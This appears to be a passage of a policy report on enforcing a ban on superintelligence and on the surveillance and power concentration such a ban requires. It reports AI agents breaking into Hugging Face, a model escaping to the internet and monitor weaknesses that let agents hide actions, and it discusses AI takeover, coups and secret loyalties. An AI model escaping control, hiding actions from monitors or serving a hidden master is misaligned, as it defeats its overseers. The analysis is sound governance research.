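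Reluctant countries might face economic sanctions and visa bans. These measures are weakest against a government willing to let its people suffer. The United Nations imposed sanctions within days of North Korea's nuclear test in October 2006, but North Korea has carried out five more tests since. Sanctions are also hard to use against the United States and China, the two countries leading the coalition. Even if both complied, Scher and colleagues estimate that an agreement between them without worldwide enforcement would last only until the next closest country caught up, probably a couple of years later.

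Export controls limit what a cheater could do, instead of punishing the cheater afterwards. The United States already uses them against China. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced chip China could buy under licence in November 2026, and that the Commerce Department had just restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, where companies can rent computing power. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own supply, although he thought it was probably many years behind. Controls therefore slow a rival down, but they also encourage it to build chip factories that a future treaty would have to monitor.

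Export controls also make a treaty harder to negotiate when their purpose is to keep one country ahead. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), an American delegation went to Switzerland in 2024 to discuss runaway AI, but the Chinese side treated the danger as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". China might trust controls more if they also stopped American companies from training larger models.

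Within a country, liability and insurance can change what companies find profitable. Liability of the kind Aguirre proposes makes a company pay after an accident, and compulsory insurance would make it pay beforehand. A company with a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a trillion dollars of damage would owe at least $1 billion a year in premiums if it had to insure the full amount. Its insurer would also have good reason to inspect its work and to charge less for safer designs.

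No insurer could pay a trillion dollars. American nuclear power stations have to carry insurance, but their combined cover is only about $16 billion, and the law caps what their operators owe. A secret government project would not buy insurance, so a ban needs something stronger than an insurance requirement to restrain states.

The last resort is force. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that in 2023 Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium whose members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." A coalition could credibly threaten this against a small state or a private group. Against a nuclear-armed state, the threatened penalty is enormous, but the coalition would be much less likely to carry it out because doing so might start a nuclear war.

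### Threatening to disable a rival's project

States might restrain one another by threats even without a treaty. This is the proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's project to build an AI that could dominate it, and that every government would know this in advance. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which two nuclear powers don't attack each other because each could destroy the other in return.

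A worried government would first spy on the project. It might then sabotage it secretly, for example by corrupting a training run, and move to overt cyberattacks if that failed. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that the final steps could include physical strikes on computing and energy infrastructure. The proposal aims to make these steps unnecessary. If both sides know that a bid for superintelligence will fail and may provoke an attack, neither should try. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also suggest ways to keep a crisis from escalating, such as making clear which actions would provoke which responses and building data centres away from cities.

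They say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not calling for attacks. They have little faith in a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want many of the capabilities it would forbid, so without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Scher and colleagues share that concern, which is why their draft treaty depends so much on inspection.

Critics doubt the comparison with nuclear weapons. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, since a country knows when it has been attacked, and that the victim can almost certainly retaliate. AI progress has no equivalent moment. A government might attack a harmless project, or wait for certainty until it was too late. States could instead draw the line at something visible, such as a computing cluster above a certain size, but a rival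 could stay just below it while improving its methods.

According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), deterrence can succeed only if each side can monitor the red line and tell its rivals where that line is. Each side must also have the means and the will to carry out its threat, and the threatened loss must be large enough to change a rival's mind. Computer security is a particular difficulty because projects need enough of it to keep terrorists and criminals from stealing their models, but little enough that foreign governments can still see their progress and sabotage them. A company that cuts its training systems off from the internet to contain its own AI may also make foreign sabotage harder.

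*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that the people in charge must already believe in the threat. MAIM will not deter a president who has never heard of it or who thinks the other side is bluffing. The arrangement would also probably be temporary, since chips and algorithms will keep improving. MIRI points out that the plan assumes a stage of development at which outsiders can detect a project and interrupt it.

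Even a successful attack on an AI project may only delay it. The Stuxnet computer worm, which researchers discovered in 2010, destroyed about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges, but Iran was soon running more than before. If each act of sabotage sets a project back six months, and the attacker manages one a year, the project will advance at half speed and eventually finish.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that capable states would probably threaten such projects even if no one had planned for it, so it is better to make the threats orderly. This fairly answers the objection that deterrence is dangerous, since an unrestrained race is dangerous too. *Against racing to AGI* agrees that the risk of escalation rises in either case, and that deterrence could give researchers more time to solve technical problems. It also raises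 the concern that states would train AI to favour themselves and police their rivals, which might make the systems more inclined to seek power, although states in a race might do the same.

Deterrence looks more useful for enforcing a treaty than for replacing one. A treaty can define what is prohibited and give everyone lawful ways to check compliance. Without those, the threat of attack applies mainly to large projects that foreign spies have already found. The threat also gives the strongest state no reason to hold back once its defences are good enough to survive an attack.

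### What earlier bans achieved

In 1963, President Kennedy feared that between 15 and 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, is part of the reason. It offered civilian nuclear technology to countries that agreed to go without nuclear weapons and accept inspections. American and Soviet protection also gave many allies less reason to want their own. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

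India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Iraq was a member when it ran a secret weapons programme that inspectors missed until after the 1991 Gulf War. Four countries, including South Africa, have built their first nuclear weapons since the treaty opened for signature, or about one every fifteen years. Civilization has survived this because governments can own nuclear weapons without using them. It might not survive if someone built a new capable optimizer every fifteen years and even one of them was misaligned.

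The treaty also let the first five nuclear powers keep their weapons, which made it easier for them to support. A ban on superintelligence would have to stop the leading countries first. They would at least be giving up something nobody has yet, though, which is easier than dismantling an arsenal. The comparison between chips and enriched uranium also has limits, since chips have far more everyday uses and a trained model, unlike uranium, can be copied over the internet.

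The Biological Weapons Convention shows that a country can secretly violate a treaty that has no inspectors. The convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, with the Soviet Union as one of its three official sponsors. Around then, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organization that became the centre of a secret weapons programme employing tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after one of its leading scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989, and Russia admitted to it in 1992.

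Some Soviet officials apparently believed that the Americans were also violating the Biological Weapons Convention. Cooperation in a stag hunt fails in the same way, when one side expects the other to defect. Governments later tried to add inspections to the convention, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft.

A large data centre is much easier to see than a germ laboratory, so a secret AI programme as large as the Soviet germ-weapons programme would be harder to hide. But a small team working on better training methods would leave hardly any more traces than the biologists did. Whistleblowers would also have to come forward much sooner. Pasechnik defected some fifteen years after Biopreparat began, whereas a thousand hidden H100s could exceed the draft treaty's training limit in 23 days.

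The most successful precedent is the Montreal Protocol, which governments signed in 1987 to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including those used in refrigeration and aerosol sprays. It took effect in 1989. Every member of the United Nations has since joined, and countries have eliminated about 99% of the chemicals it controls. Rich countries paid poorer ones to switch and gave them about ten more years to do it. Members also restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed out, so joining was usually the better deal.

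Some producers still cheated. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, and others later traced about half of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese government cracked down. Scientists had detected the cheating from atmospheric measurements, without factory inspections, and the ozone layer could tolerate a few years of it.

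A secret training run leaves no chemical trace like that of the substances banned under the Montreal Protocol, and one violation might cause irreversible harm. The larger difference is that chemical companies found substitutes, so people could keep their refrigerators. Specialized AI could replace some of what superintelligence promises, such as new drugs, but it would not satisfy a government that wanted to dominate its rivals. A ban can copy the protocol's payments, extra time to comply and trade rules, but superintelligence would be harder to give up than the banned chemicals were.

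### What governments and companies had agreed by December 2026

In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until most scientists agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported going ahead. Scher and colleagues wrote their draft treaty partly to show what such a ban would look like in practice. The proposed ban is the right measure for preventing the creation of misaligned AI, but the statement has no legal force.

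Companies have found it hard to hold back alone. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. As Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The change fits the middle column of the game, where a developer that stops while others race gets the worst result. Even the old pledge could have stopped only Anthropic's own systems.

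In September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to bringing in evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Evaluators could warn the public about a dangerous project, but they have no power to stop it. An enforceable agreement on pace could delay such a project, but only at companies that took part. The agreement may also be legally risky. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Competition law normally protects customers from companies that agree to hold back a product, so governments would probably have to authorize a coordinated halt.

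OpenAI stopped some of its work in 2026. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some uses of its frontier models in research clusters, and it says that meeting higher security standards has caused great cost and delay. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company also paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. After a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet in September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models altogether. That pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

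The pauses show that a leading developer can stop quickly when it has a specific fault to repair. But eleven days is only about 6% of a six-month lead, so the pauses are little evidence of whether a company would stop for years. OpenAI also chose when to resume training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that it did so on 1 October. Three weeks later, the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research disclosed weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. A pause like this can delay a system, but it prevents the system's creation only for as long as the company chooses.

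On 29 September, six American technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI). They agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team and an external auditor check the monitoring controls, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to hire the auditors by the end of the year. They are to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, and will aim for the board committees to meet by the same date.

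The Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) quotes President Trump calling it "morally binding". A company could comply fully and still build a superintelligence, because the Accord covers how developers monitor their models but doesn't limit what they create. Trump's task force is also considering how existing liability laws might apply to AI companies, which could make accidents more expensive for them. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act shares many of the Accord's principles, such as risk management and independent evaluation. A law would be harder to ignore, but Crowell & Moring's description of the bill mentions no power to forbid a training run.

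The European Union has stronger legal powers. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risks, and requires the developer to assess and reduce them. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, test models itself and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market, which could deter a company that depends on European customers. But the Act exempts research and development done before a model reaches the market. A company could therefore train a capable optimizer in another country, or use one only inside its laboratories abroad, without needing the Commission's permission.

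A ban would need the support of the United States and China above all, and they have at least started to talk. In November 2024 they agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. According to the Los Angeles Times, the Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the dialogue until Anthropic's model Mythos alarmed both governments in the spring of 2026. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that in September the two presidents agreed on a channel for communicating about AI safety. Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reports that future talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to groups outside government.

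At their latest meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US and China agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. Xi Jinping also called for AI to remain under human control at all times, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The two governments' agreements so far cover how to use AI or what to do after an accident, and neither government has promised to stop building more powerful systems. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods of testing models before release, but that Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

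The incident channel could still make a later ban easier to run. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology policy specialist Paul Triolo says both countries would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before they warn each other. This would give officials some practice in exchanging sensitive information and agreeing on a common threshold. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, is less hopeful. He thinks China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, and that the modest results of the September summit may be near the most the two countries can manage.

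## The surveillance and concentrated power that each route requires

One misaligned capable optimizer could be fatal, so an authority enforcing a ban has to find nearly all forbidden work, wherever it happens, and stop it in time. A guardian AI needs a similar reach, whether it stops people from building dangerous systems or defeats the systems afterwards. Most laws require less enforcement because they can tolerate some violations. Police don't prevent every burglary, and few people would give them the powers to do so.

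| Approach | What the authority must watch | For how long | Who gives the orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pivotal act | Any place where people could rebuild a rival project | As long as anyone could rebuild one | The project that acted first, unless it hands over control |
| Standing guardian | AI systems in use, and signs of an attack anywhere | As long as people build AI | A company, a government or the guardian itself |
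| Ban, as in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty | Chips, data centres, training runs and some researchers | Until developers can build superintelligence safely, perhaps decades | A council on which the United States and China each have a veto |

A ban seems less intrusive than a guardian at first, because few people own enough chips to need inspecting. It also depends on thousands of officials, any of whom might refuse an improper order or report it to a journalist. A guardian could do the same work with very few people, which would make it faster but also easier for its operators to misuse.

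### Bostrom's high-tech panopticon

The best-known argument for much stronger policing covers any technology that would let a few people destroy civilization. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a technology regardless of the punishment. That would be over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion, and states would have to catch each of them while they were still preparing.

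To show what this might involve, he imagines a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones facing in several directions. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police or a drone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can watch them, as in most buildings and vehicles. Software blurs intimate parts of the body, and both AI and human supervisors monitor the officers for abuse. If the system cost about $140 per person a year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1% of global output, and it might pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime.

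Bostrom doesn't expect people to accept this readily, but he thinks they might after losing a few cities. They might even support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners.

Policing within each state would not give full protection, because a single state that refused to take part could shelter the attacker. Bostrom compares such a state, even one that refuses only because its constitution protects privacy, to a failed state that harbours pirates. Domestic surveillance also would not stop governments from racing each other, and it may make their conflicts worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on states good at taxing and conscripting their citizens. Bostrom concludes that general protection requires effective global governance as well as policing. On his argument, one superpower strong enough to impose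 the rules in an emergency would be enough.

Bostrom lists several drawbacks. Despots could use the system to protect themselves from rebellion, and an intolerant majority could force its views on everyone else. People who believed everything they said was recorded might become cautious and conventional. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, it might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way to live. Bostrom argues that the vulnerable world hypothesis provides an additional reason to build such capacities, which is stronger the more probable the hypothesis is, but he does not say whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

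Bostrom also doubts that governments can wait until the danger is obvious. A worldwide system would take many years to build, while a dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to respond. Governments could build the system early and leave most of it switched off, but this would create what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later ruler would only have to turn it on. He argues that a careful project started in calm times might still lower the risk of tyranny if it replaced a hasty one started in a crisis. This defence works only if the crisis would otherwise have come; if not, the careful project would add a risk of tyranny without preventing a greater one.

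### One authority at the highest level

In an earlier note, *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) introduced the term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and control major features of its territory, such as taxation. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Even a moral code could become one if its followers favoured each other and could detect cheats, because everyone else would then have a reason to adopt it.

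Bostrom imagines a superintelligent singleton that, unlike a large bureaucracy, would be almost undetectable in daily life and would enforce a few background rules, such as basic security. People living under it could pursue very different goals, as they do in a liberal democracy.

A project that carried out a lasting pivotal act would be a singleton, or close to one, since it could stop any rival from appearing. The council in Scher and colleagues' draft would not be a singleton, because the United States or China could block its decisions or leave. These limits on the council also make the ban less reliable, so anyone who wants a fully reliable ban has reason to want something closer to a singleton.

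The main attraction of a singleton is that it could end arms races and other contests that leave everyone worse off. The main danger is that if it goes bad, nothing outside it can correct it. A badly governed country today may fall behind its competitors, lose people to emigration, or face reformers who have seen how well the neighbours live. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures, though a good one might deliberately preserve a variety of societies as a precaution.

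Bostrom thinks life from Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually. He also thinks surveillance and mind control might make it permanent. If so, refusing to create an enforcer now might leave the job to whoever wins a later contest. But his evidence is mostly the historical trend from small bands to states and international organizations, which has not yet produced a world government.

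### Why critics distrust the remedy

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objects that Bostrom looks for new benefits of stronger government but treats its costs as already well known. He argues that someone who speculates about unfamiliar technologies should also look for unfamiliar ways in which government could go wrong. He adds that "bad cases make bad law" and that it's very hard to weigh an unlikely disaster that calls for more government against an equally unlikely one that calls for less.

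He also doubts that small groups are becoming more destructive, and says he has never seen a data series showing it. He quotes Anders Sandberg, who plotted an index of how lethal weapons are. The index rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. One reader replied that someone who steals a weapon doesn't pay what it cost to build.

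This is a good reason to doubt that the world is already vulnerable in the way Bostrom describes. It is less reassuring about capable AI, because an AI that could do the work of a large support team would remove the obstacle that has held small groups back.

Another critic argues that a global surveillance state would be among the gravest dangers. Governments have carried out many of the worst killings in history, and the Khmer Rouge alone executed nearly 20% of Cambodia's population. A state with a mandate to protect humanity forever must stay in power to do so, which would give it reason to crush dissent, whatever its original intentions. It would also have reason to hold back harmless inventions, since economic growth creates new groups that demand influence, as merchants did in feudal Europe. To watch everyone, it would need an AI that had access to most of what people see and hear and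 was connected to armed police, and few systems would be more dangerous if misaligned.

The same critic prefers rapid progress in an open society, arguing that most dangerous inventions have an antidote and that faster progress would produce it sooner. Cheap vaccines, for example, could provide much of the protection that surveillance of laboratories would. But an antidote to a capable misaligned optimizer has to be ready before the first one attacks. A guardian AI might be such an antidote, though it would bring back many of the powers the critic wants to avoid. The critic accepts narrower oversight of particular technologies, including AI, if governments can regulate them precisely.

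A reader of an essay advocating AI regulation raised a related objection, that preventing unaligned AGI indefinitely would take a regime more stable than any state in history. The reader could not imagine an institution with the power to do this but not to silence dissidents or enrich itself. Democracies divide power because they don't expect their leaders to be selfless. The author expected democracy and free expression to survive, and compared the rules to ordinary regulation, which often stops companies and researchers from doing what they want. He also argued that the world would need nearly the same rules even after someone had built an aligned AGI.

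Both could be right at different times. Rules for a few dozen large data centres do resemble ordinary regulation, but they probably won't stay that mild if they must hold for centuries while the forbidden work becomes easier every year.

### How operators could use a guardian to seize power

A would-be dictator needs soldiers, officials and engineers, many of whom might refuse. Hadshar argues in *Extreme power concentration* that AI could make most of them unnecessary. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, but a small group with a large AI workforce might manage a project as ambitious without having to persuade anyone else that it was right. Coups have almost never happened in mature democracies, but they might in future, partly because plotters may no longer need other people's cooperation.

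Tom Davidson and colleagues at the research organization Forethought examined the danger in a 2025 report, *AI-enabled coups*. They were concerned about three arrangements in particular, and a guardian could involve all of them:

- Singular loyalty. The AI obeys a particular leader instead of the law. A guardian that simply followed its operators' orders would be like this by design.
- Secret loyalty. The AI appears to serve an institution but really serves someone else. Hadshar warns that later generations of AI might inherit the hidden loyalty, which a guardian could pass on through its upgrades.
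- Exclusive access. Only a few people can use the most capable systems. A guardian's makers would want this, because its defence depends on staying ahead of everybody else's AI.

The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, which introduces an interview with Davidson, puts the likelihood of such coups at about 10% over the next 30 years. This can only be a rough judgement, because there are no past cases to calculate it from.

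Exclusive access to AI can arise without bad intentions. *The coup that arrived early* argues that it already exists in Glasswing, a programme that gave a closed network of partners early access to AI capabilities withheld from the public. Glasswing is a good example of how security can justify limiting access, but it isn't evidence that anyone was planning to seize power.

A coup could also happen without soldiers. Hadshar describes a fictional company, Apex AI, whose systems learn to do AI research in 2029. Fearing China, the US government merges all American AI development into one project under a nine-member council. Apex gets only three seats, but it supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. When the president tries to block an Apex merger in 2032, the council's models predict economic collapse and the proposal fails. By 2035 the company's executives could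 take over openly but don't need to, because their systems already steer every important decision.

A ban would reduce some of these dangers, since nobody could use a superintelligence to seize power if none existed, but it would create others. Governments would hold most of the world's advanced chips at sites they controlled, and officials with access to those sites might secretly train a system of their own. They would also know more about any rival's work than the rival knew about theirs.

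A misaligned AI could take power from the people who used it to stage a coup. A comment on *AI-enabled coups* argues that those people would have to trust the AI and could not easily use other people to keep it under control. The dangers of tyranny and misalignment therefore partly overlap, and some safeguards reduce both.

Davidson and colleagues recommend transparency, outside audits and public accountability for the safeguards in AI projects. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* suggests publishing detailed specifications of how AI systems should behave, inspecting the systems for secret loyalties, and sharing powerful capabilities among many organizations so that none can dominate the rest. It warns that sharing capabilities also has risks. These risks are severe for a guardian, because every organization that received an equally capable system might lose control of it. A guardian's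 makers could more safely share the power to inspect it and veto its actions.

Hadshar thinks audits and internal security are practical, but points out that people in authority might remove them once they become inconvenient. Audits protect against a coup only if the operators can't dismiss the auditors, or if others notice the dismissal in time to respond.

### Weighing extinction against lock-in

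An authority that prevents extinction might produce a different permanent loss, in the form of a cruel regime that nobody can remove. A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let a free and flourishing future be worth 1 and extinction 0. Without the authority, extinction has a probability *p*, so the expected value of the future is 1 − *p*. With it, the probability falls to *q*, but if humanity survives there is a chance *r* of ending up permanently under a bad regime of value *v*. The expected value is then (1 − *q*)(1 − *r* + *rv*), and the authority is worth having if

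*r* < (*p* − *q*) / ((1 − *q*)(1 − *v*)).

The table gives the highest acceptable chance of a bad regime, assuming the authority removes four-fifths of the extinction risk. The numbers are illustrative.

| Extinction risk without the authority | If the regime is half as good as a free future | If it is no better than extinction | If it is as bad as a free future is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
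| 10% | 16% | 8% | 4% |
| 50% | 89% | 44% | 22% |

Two people who agree about how easily power corrupts can therefore still disagree about whether to create the authority, because one thinks extinction is far more likely. If the risk of extinction is 1%, almost any real danger of permanent tyranny is reason enough not to create it, but if the risk is 50%, even a very risky authority may be worth having.

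The comparison also depends on what would happen without an enforcer. Suppose there were still a 10% chance of a permanent regime no better than extinction, perhaps because somebody staged a coup with unregulated AI. The acceptable risk in the 10% row would then rise from about 8% to about 17%.

Whether a tyranny would be permanent matters even more. If humanity could otherwise last a million years, a thousand years of worthless tyranny would take up 0.1% of that time, while extinction would eliminate all of it. Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* calls its author's own case for societies lasting billions of years "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden and colleagues make a fuller technical case, but if they are wrong and bad regimes eventually fall, the argument for accepting an enforcer becomes much stronger.

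Stagnation is also a kind of lock-in. Even a ban that works perfectly and never turns oppressive might forever deprive people of whatever safe superintelligence could have given them. In the 10% row, a permanent ban with no risk of tyranny is worthwhile only if a future without such AI is worth at least 92% of one with it. People who hope that AI will cure most diseases or settle other planets might value it much lower. A temporary ban is far easier to justify, since a fifty-year delay takes up only 0.005% of a million-year future, but its supporters need some assurance that it will end.

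All these figures give people far in the future the same weight as people alive now. Someone who cares mainly about people alive now would give much more weight to fifty years of delayed medicine or a lifetime under surveillance. Others think it is wrong to put everyone under constant surveillance, whatever the total.

### Keeping the enforcer within its job

Supporters of a ban can reply that inspectors need to watch chips, not people. The draft treaty allows sixteen unmonitored H100s, which would exempt nearly every household from monitoring, and a register of chips is of little use for finding dissidents. The treaty's limits on research are more worrying, because officials who interview scientists, read their code and pay informants learn much about what the scientists think and whom they know. A government that wanted to use the ban for political policing would probably start with the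 research limits.

Better design could limit what the watchers learn. Bostrom suggests "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must agree before a surveillance system can operate, and each official sees only the information needed for a particular decision, with names removed where possible. For chips, such a system might let inspectors confirm that a data centre had run only approved work without seeing the work itself. Bostrom sees no fundamental technical barrier to structured transparency but leaves open whether anyone could achieve it in practice. Even if cryptography restricted who could read the records, a legislature could still add political organizing to the list of forbidden activities.

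Divided control deals with abuse more directly, but it can also prevent the enforcer from acting. Suppose five independent bodies hold keys to a guardian's most dangerous powers. Each has a 10% chance of agreeing to a proposed abuse and a 10% chance of refusing a justified request in an emergency.

| Keys required | Chance that an abuse goes ahead | Chance that a justified response fails |
|---|---|---|
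| Any one of five | 41% | 0.001% |
| Any three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

A majority rule does well on both counts, provided the keyholders are independent. Hadshar's council had nine members, but they all got their information from one company's AI. If there were a 2% chance that a shared adviser misled all five keyholders at once, the risk of abuse would be at least 2% under any of these rules. The keyholders would need separate sources of advice and a way to check whether an emergency was real before they approved a drastic response.

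An expiry clause would make the enforcer's powers lapse unless legislators renewed them. The draft treaty already has a narrow one for emergency changes to its thresholds. A broader clause would help most with a temporary ban, because officials would have to show regularly that the danger remained. But if the ban were still necessary, a lapse could be fatal. If legislators voted every five years and had a 2% chance each time of wrongly letting the ban end, the chance of at least one such mistake over a century would be about 33%. Governments could reduce this risk by letting only the most intrusive powers expire, such as searches without a warrant, while the limits on training stayed in force. An expiry clause would not work if the enforcer had become strong enough to ignore the vote.

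### If dangerous AI can run on ordinary computers

Narrow monitoring of chips would stop working if builders could make a capable optimizer with computers that people already own. Computers would then be like the glass and metal in Bostrom's story of easily made nuclear weapons, too common and useful to confiscate. Inspectors could still watch large data centres, which might prevent the most powerful systems, but they would miss systems built on home computers.

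The enforcer would have to check what billions of machines were doing. Bostrom notes that his panopticon would not need to break encryption, because its cameras could see everything people typed and had on their screens. The cameras would catch someone setting up a forbidden program, but they would reveal much less about one already running unattended. To find it, the enforcer might need monitoring software on every computer and the power to punish anyone who removed it.

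Structured transparency could still reduce the harm. The monitoring software might report only signs of forbidden AI work and keep everything else private unless several independent bodies approved a search. But it would have to be on every machine, and whoever controlled its updates could change what it looked for. Expiry clauses would help little, since the danger would last until somebody found a reliable defence against misaligned AI. Divided control would remain useful because it limits who can give orders, however many computers the authority watches.

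A standing guardian might avoid some of this intrusion by watching for attacks instead of inspecting private computers. It could leave a home computer alone until the AI on it tried to copy itself, steal money or order dangerous materials. That would preserve much more privacy, but only if the guardian could reliably defeat a hostile AI that had already begun its attack. Otherwise, the guardian's operators would have the same reason as any other enforcer to inspect private computers.

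## Using the two routes together or one after the other

A ban could give researchers time to build a trustworthy guardian AI, and aligned AI could help inspectors enforce a ban. How much the world would need both depends partly on what would change if researchers solved alignment.

### Whether aligned AI would make regulation unnecessary

Otto Barten, co-author of the offence-defence study that introduced LogiCore-7, argues in *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* that even if alignment is solved, the world will need regulation unless an aligned AI carries out a pivotal act. Careless people could still run unsafe systems, so governments would have to keep advanced AI away from them. Rules that can keep advanced AI from almost everyone can also keep it from the leading companies, which would amount to a pause. If governments could maintain that pause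 forever, misaligned AI would never threaten humanity, even if nobody solved alignment. Solving it would therefore hardly change the rules, except to exempt a few companies that regulators considered safe.

Barten concludes that people who want to prevent extinction should put regulation ahead of alignment research. In his view, companies could work on alignment because they want to sell AI, and they should have to prove their systems are safe. He admits that nobody can say very precisely how likely any of these plans is to work.

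His claim that the rules would be nearly the same is right about everyone without an exemption, since inspectors would have to look for hidden chips either way. It is less convincing about the exempt companies. Their research would continue, some of it would leak, and thieves would have better models to steal, so the limits on everyone else would become ineffective sooner than under a complete ban. But a ban with exemptions would probably be easier to pass, because the most influential companies could stay in business.

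The opposing view is that a lasting ban is necessary only if technical alignment fails. An AI that people could trust to improve itself and expand would gain so large a lead in resources that no later system could defeat it, so governments could lift the ban once such an AI existed.

The two sides disagree mostly about whether aligned AI will become able to stop a takeover before a careless builder's AI becomes able to attempt one. If it will, regulation only has to last until the defence is ready. If it won't, or if people refuse to give a guardian the powers it needs, regulation has to continue long after someone solves alignment. Nobody can settle this by studying today's systems. But both sides have reason to want restrictions until the answer is clear, so they disagree more about when a ban could end than about whether to start one.

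They also disagree about how to win support for one. A defender of the opposing view thinks the main obstacle is doubt that AI will be misaligned, so research demonstrating misalignment would do the most to persuade governments. Barten has found that most people readily believe AI could be misaligned but doubt that it will soon be powerful enough to take over.

### A temporary ban with conditions for ending it

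In the simplest combination, governments halt dangerous development, researchers work on alignment in the meantime, and governments lift the restrictions when agreed conditions hold. Scher and colleagues suggest four such conditions for their draft treaty:

- Alignment researchers have spent years successfully solving problems in their field.
- Experts agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence.
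- Governments have strong controls against misuse and the spread of dangerous systems.
- A globally monitored project is ready to develop AI with proper caution.

Governments might also want answers to mass unemployment and the concentration of power first. Scher and colleagues leave the details open, and the conditions are hard to apply as they stand. Researchers would build their track record on systems much weaker than a superintelligence, because the treaty forbids anything stronger, and methods that work on weak systems may fail on strong ones. Experts disagree so widely now that they might never reach a consensus, which would make a temporary ban permanent.

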